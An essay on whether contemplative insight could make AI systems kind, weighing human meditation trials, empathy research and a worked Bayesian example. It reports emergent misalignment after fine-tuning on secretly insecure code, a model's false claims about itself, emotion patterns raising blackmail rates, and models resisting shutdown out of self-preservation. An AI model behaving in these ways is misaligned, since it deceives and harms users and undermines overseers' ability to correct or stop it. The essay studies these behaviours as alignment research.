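Knowing right from wrong doesn't seem to be enough to make a model good, because a model can fairly easily be made malicious without losing that knowledge. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues gave GPT-4o extra training on examples in which an assistant writes code with security holes and doesn't tell the user. The model then began giving malicious answers to questions that had nothing to do with code.

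Owain Evans, who led the research, discusses this line of work in an interview on the *80,000 Hours* podcast. Qureshi's introduction to the interview lists some of the results. Models suggested stealing cargo from ships, invited Hitler's cabinet to an imaginary dinner party of historical figures, and wrote a story about travelling back in time to kill Einstein in his crib.

Betley's team also ran a version in which the user asked for insecure code for a legitimate reason, such as a class on computer security. The code was just as insecure, but the model didn't become malicious, so the technical content wasn't responsible. The model in the original experiment seems to have learned what kind of assistant would secretly give people dangerous code, and then behaved like that assistant elsewhere.

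The training would not have removed what GPT-4o knew about ethics, and the model probably needed some of that knowledge to be so consistently villainous, because choosing shocking answers requires knowing what people find objectionable. In Anthropic's advice training, by contrast, a small, narrow set of examples improved behaviour far outside that set.

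## How much do findings about people tell us about AI?

Laukkonen and colleagues argue that methods for countering people's biases are "plausibly applicable to systems trained on human culture and language", partly because language models show many of the same biases. If so, disappointing results might carry over too. Three months of learning to observe their thoughts didn't clearly make people more generous, so a similar change might not make an AI kinder.

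That conclusion needs three premises:

1. The training gave people real insight.
2. The insight didn't make them kinder.
3. Whatever kept insight from making them kinder would also keep it from making an AI kinder.

We already have reasons to doubt the first two premises. The ReSource Project's Perspective module taught only part of what contemplatives mean by insight, and the trial could easily have missed a modest benefit. Whether the third is true depends on how people and AI systems differ.

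### People start out caring

People who take meditation courses belong to a species whose infants die without care. *Caring animals and care ethics* describes parenting as one of the main settings in which empathy may have evolved, because parents who notice what their young need raise them more successfully. *Understanding social attachment as a window into the neural basis of prosocial behavior* mentions rhesus monkeys that refused to pull a chain for food when doing so also shocked another monkey, and rats that stopped pressing a lever for the same reason. The rats may just have disliked their neighbour's distress, but even that dislike gives an animal some reason not to hurt others, and it doesn't require any insight into the self.

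Böckler and colleagues suggest that their training in care worked by activating a biological system that evolved for bonding between parents and children. The trial did not test this, but they point to studies in which compassion training increased activity in brain regions involved in reward and affiliation. If they are right, the training strengthened a capacity the participants already had.

An AI has no evolutionary history of raising children, which is a reason to doubt that either insight or compassion exercises would affect it as they affect people. For compassion, though, developers don't need to rely on the human trials, because they have direct evidence that training a model on good values can improve its behaviour.

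### Understanding people without caring about them

Some people seem to understand others fairly well but care little about them. *Feeling, caring, knowing* (Jones, Happé and colleagues, 2010) compared 96 boys aged 9 to 16, including 21 with psychopathic tendencies (antisocial behaviour combined with callousness), 21 with autism, and 31 comparison boys with neither.

In one task, the boys heard about a boy who hides some chocolate from a girl, not knowing that she is watching through a window. They had to work out where he thinks she will look for it. The boys with psychopathic tendencies did not do significantly worse than the comparison boys on tasks like this, but they said they would care less about how another boy felt if they were aggressive towards him. The autistic boys had more trouble than the comparison boys working out what others were thinking, but reported as much concern for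 victims.

The callous boys' lack of concern is not surprising, since the researchers chose them partly for their callousness. Their performance on the chocolate task is more informative, but with groups this small, the study would miss a moderate deficit more often than not. Later findings are more mixed. *Understanding empathy deficits and emotion dysregulation in psychopathy* cites two meta-analyses that found psychopathic people worse at both understanding and sharing feelings, with a slightly larger deficit in sharing them. *Facial emotion recognition, empathy & psychopathic traits* cites a review by Larsen and colleagues that found no consistent empathy deficit.

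The studies give some reason to think that understanding and concern can occur separately, even in humans, though it would be wrong to say that psychopathic people understand everyone perfectly and feel nothing. But working out where someone will look for chocolate is very different from recognizing that the self is an illusion. Boys like those studied would be good candidates for a trial that teaches insight without any training in care.

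### Where does an AI's character come from?

A language model first learns to predict text, mostly written by people. To predict a story about a man asked to recommend a friend for a job that the man secretly wants himself, the model has to represent what each of them wants. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) argue that models learn to simulate a huge range of characters in this way, and that later training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. They are unsure how complete this account is, since some of a model's behaviour might not come from any character.

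If the account is roughly right, an AI starts with some basis for compassion. It learns to act like devoted parents and generous strangers as well as con artists and tyrants, so its kindness depends on which character later training brings out.

It is hard to compare people with models because a model may imitate the way books portray insight. Suppose insight had no effect on people's kindness, but most books portrayed wise monks as gentle. A model trained on those books might become gentler when asked to reflect on emptiness, because that is how a wise monk in a book would behave. If the books portrayed sages as cold and detached, the same request might make the model colder, even if insight made real people kind.

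If contemplative prompts improve a model's behaviour in an experiment, the result may reveal more about how people write about insight than about what insight does. Developers could still use prompts that worked. But Sprigler (2026), in *Toward Contemplative LLM*, notes that it is still hard to assess whether and how contemplative principles improve alignment across varied situations.

### Does an AI have a self to see through?

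Insight into no-self is supposed to change how a person experiences being someone, but nobody knows whether AI systems experience anything. In *Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model*, Shiller, Duffy and colleagues (2026) combined several leading theories of consciousness and concluded that the evidence was against the language models of 2024 being conscious, but not decisively. The result might be different for newer models.

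Asking a model whether it fears death doesn't settle whether it does. *Who Put the I in AI?* (2026) argues that what language models say about themselves is good evidence of how developers trained them, but not of whether the statements are true. Marks and colleagues describe a Claude model that ran a vending machine business and told a customer it would deliver the goods in person, and that it was wearing a navy blue blazer and a red tie. A model can say that it fears death, or that it doesn't, just as fluently as this one described its clothes.

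Lacking a sense of self isn't enough to make an AI compassionate, though it might make compassion easier because the AI would have nothing to defend. A thermostat has no sense of self either, and it isn't compassionate. A Buddhist could reply that insight means seeing through the self, which is different from never having had one. That is a fair reply, but then it's unclear whether an AI without experiences could have this insight at all.

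Laukkonen and colleagues hope that features with a similar function would be enough, but acknowledge that human mental functions may depend on the brain's biology. If so, copying the brain's computations might not produce a similar mind.

### Failure tells us more than success

People usually have some disposition to care about others. If deeper insight doesn't make them kinder, it would be surprising if insight alone made an AI without that disposition kind. But if insight does make people kinder, we still couldn't conclude that it would work for such an AI, because the effect might depend on the disposition people already have.

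Nearly all people already care about someone, while an AI may start with less concern for others. If insight alone does little to make people kinder, that is evidence that it wouldn't be enough for an AI either. If insight does make people kinder, it may do so by removing obstacles to concern they already have, in which case it might do nothing for an AI that has no such concern.

Findings about people may be a weak guide to AI, because human biology could prevent insight from taking effect. The Tibetan monastics whom Nichols and colleagues surveyed almost completely rejected the idea of an unchanging core self, rating it 1.7 out of 7 on average, but were still very afraid of death. According to Lion's Roar's *Study Suggests Tibetan Buddhist Monastics Have an Above-average Fear of Death*, the researchers speculate that this fear may be too instinctive for a philosophical belief to control.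 Compassion also has to compete with other evolved motives, such as the self-focused competitiveness mentioned in *Compassion*, an article on its evolution and use in psychotherapy.

An AI might not have these obstacles. Laukkonen and colleagues suggest that developers could make insight part of how a machine models the world, so nobody would have to keep enforcing it.

The training may also have been too short. Half an hour a day for three months is about 45 hours of practice, while the practitioners who had completed long retreats in the Dordogne averaged about 40,000. Böckler and colleagues ask whether six or nine months of training in care would have had a larger effect than three, and the same question applies to training in insight. Although reading about insight isn't the same as having it, a developer could train a model on far more contemplative text than any monk could read in a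 lifetime.

These are good reasons not to treat the human results as decisive, but we can't safely assume that an AI would be free of fear and self-interest. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) looked for 171 emotion concepts inside Claude Sonnet 4.5, including "afraid" and "desperate". They had the model write short stories in which characters felt each emotion, and identified the internal activity that went with it. Strengthening some of these patterns changed which activities the model preferred. They also found that emotion concepts affect how often the model blackmails people or misbehaves in other ways.

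This doesn't show that Claude feels afraid. The researchers say these patterns don't imply subjective experience, and they found no lasting emotional state in the model's activity. But a model that has learned from human writing how desperate people behave might act the same way when someone threatens to shut it down. An AI without anything like fear could also have reasons to protect itself, because it can achieve most goals more easily if nobody turns it off.

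Even without these obstacles, an AI might not become kinder through insight, because it may have no underlying kindness for insight to release.

### How far should a null result move us?

An example with invented numbers shows how much a disappointing trial might matter. Suppose that before seeing any results, someone thinks there is a 50% chance that insight alone makes people kind. A three-month trial then finds no benefit. She thinks there was a 40% chance of this null result if insight alone does make people kind, because three months may be too short, and a 90% chance if it doesn't. Her new estimate is:

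(0.5 × 0.4) / (0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.9) ≈ 31%

She also thinks that if insight alone makes people kind, there is a 50% chance that it would make an AI kind. If it doesn't work in people, she puts the chance for AI at 10%. Her estimates for AI before and after the trial are:

Before: 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 30%

After: 0.31 × 0.5 + 0.69 × 0.1 ≈ 22%

Her estimate falls by 19 percentage points for people but by only 8 for AI, because she thinks people are an imperfect guide to AI. If she were certain that insight alone failed in people, she would be fairly confident that it would fail in AI too, giving it a 10% chance of working. But if she were certain that it worked in people, she would still give it only a 50% chance of working in AI.

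The result depends on how she thinks people and AI differ:

| What she believes | Chance for AI if it works in people | Chance for AI if it doesn't | Before the trial | After the trial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People are a partial guide | 50% | 10% | 30% | 22% |
| Human biology often blocks insight | 50% | 30% | 40% | 36% |
| Insight needs evolved concern to work | 20% | 2% | 11% | 8% |
| People are no guide at all | 30% | 30% | 30% | 30% |

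A single short trial doesn't change her mind much about AI in any of these cases. Someone would be overreacting if they went from optimism to certainty of doom because of the ReSource Project, or became confident about AI because a meditation course made volunteers kinder.

More trials of the same kind might not help much either. Four independent trials that all found no benefit would reduce her estimate for people to about 4% by the same calculation. But if three months is too short for insight to develop, all four would miss the benefit for the same reason, so she shouldn't treat them as independent. One trial with much more experienced practitioners could be more informative than several repeats.

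### Should developers aim at understanding or care?

Developers can decide what to build before knowing whether insight is enough to make an AI kind. Also training the AI to care about people would waste some effort if insight is enough, but relying on insight alone could produce an indifferent AI if it isn't. With the invented numbers, relying on insight alone would fail about 78% of the time. Even if the chance of failure were only 10%, it would usually make sense to train for care too.

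Care without understanding can also go wrong. Laukkonen and colleagues call this "dumb compassion" and give the example of someone who gets attached to being "the helper". An AI with this fault might keep reassuring a patient who wants to know how ill he is, or make decisions for people who would rather make their own. To help someone well, an AI has to understand what they want and recognise when it might be wrong.

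Developers should aim for both understanding and care, without expecting understanding to produce care. The order may also matter, because if insight makes an agent better at pursuing whatever it already values, giving a system more insight before checking its values would be risky.

The account from Marks and colleagues suggests a way to train AI to care. They recommend adding stories about AIs that behave admirably to the text a model learns from, since many famous fictional AIs are bad role models. They cite an experiment by Tice and colleagues in which adding descriptions of well-behaved AIs to the early training text made the finished assistant behave better, while adding descriptions of badly behaved ones made it behave worse.

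They also recommend asking what kind of character would give the answer a model is learning to give. For example, if a company wants a model to keep its instructions confidential, training it to say that it doesn't know them could teach it to be a character who lies. It would be better to train it to say that it can't share them. Similarly, rewarding a model for talking about boundless compassion might only teach it to be a character who talks about compassion. Developers would do better to reward it for helping people when that makes its assigned task harder.

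Contemplative ideas could still be useful for something other than producing kindness. Marks and colleagues want AIs to be comfortable with being turned off or modified, and they note that such characters are rare in fiction. Buddhist writing describes many people who don't cling to their own survival, so it might provide some role models. But a character who is calm about its own end could be just as calm about other people's deaths, so developers would still have to teach it to care whether people live.
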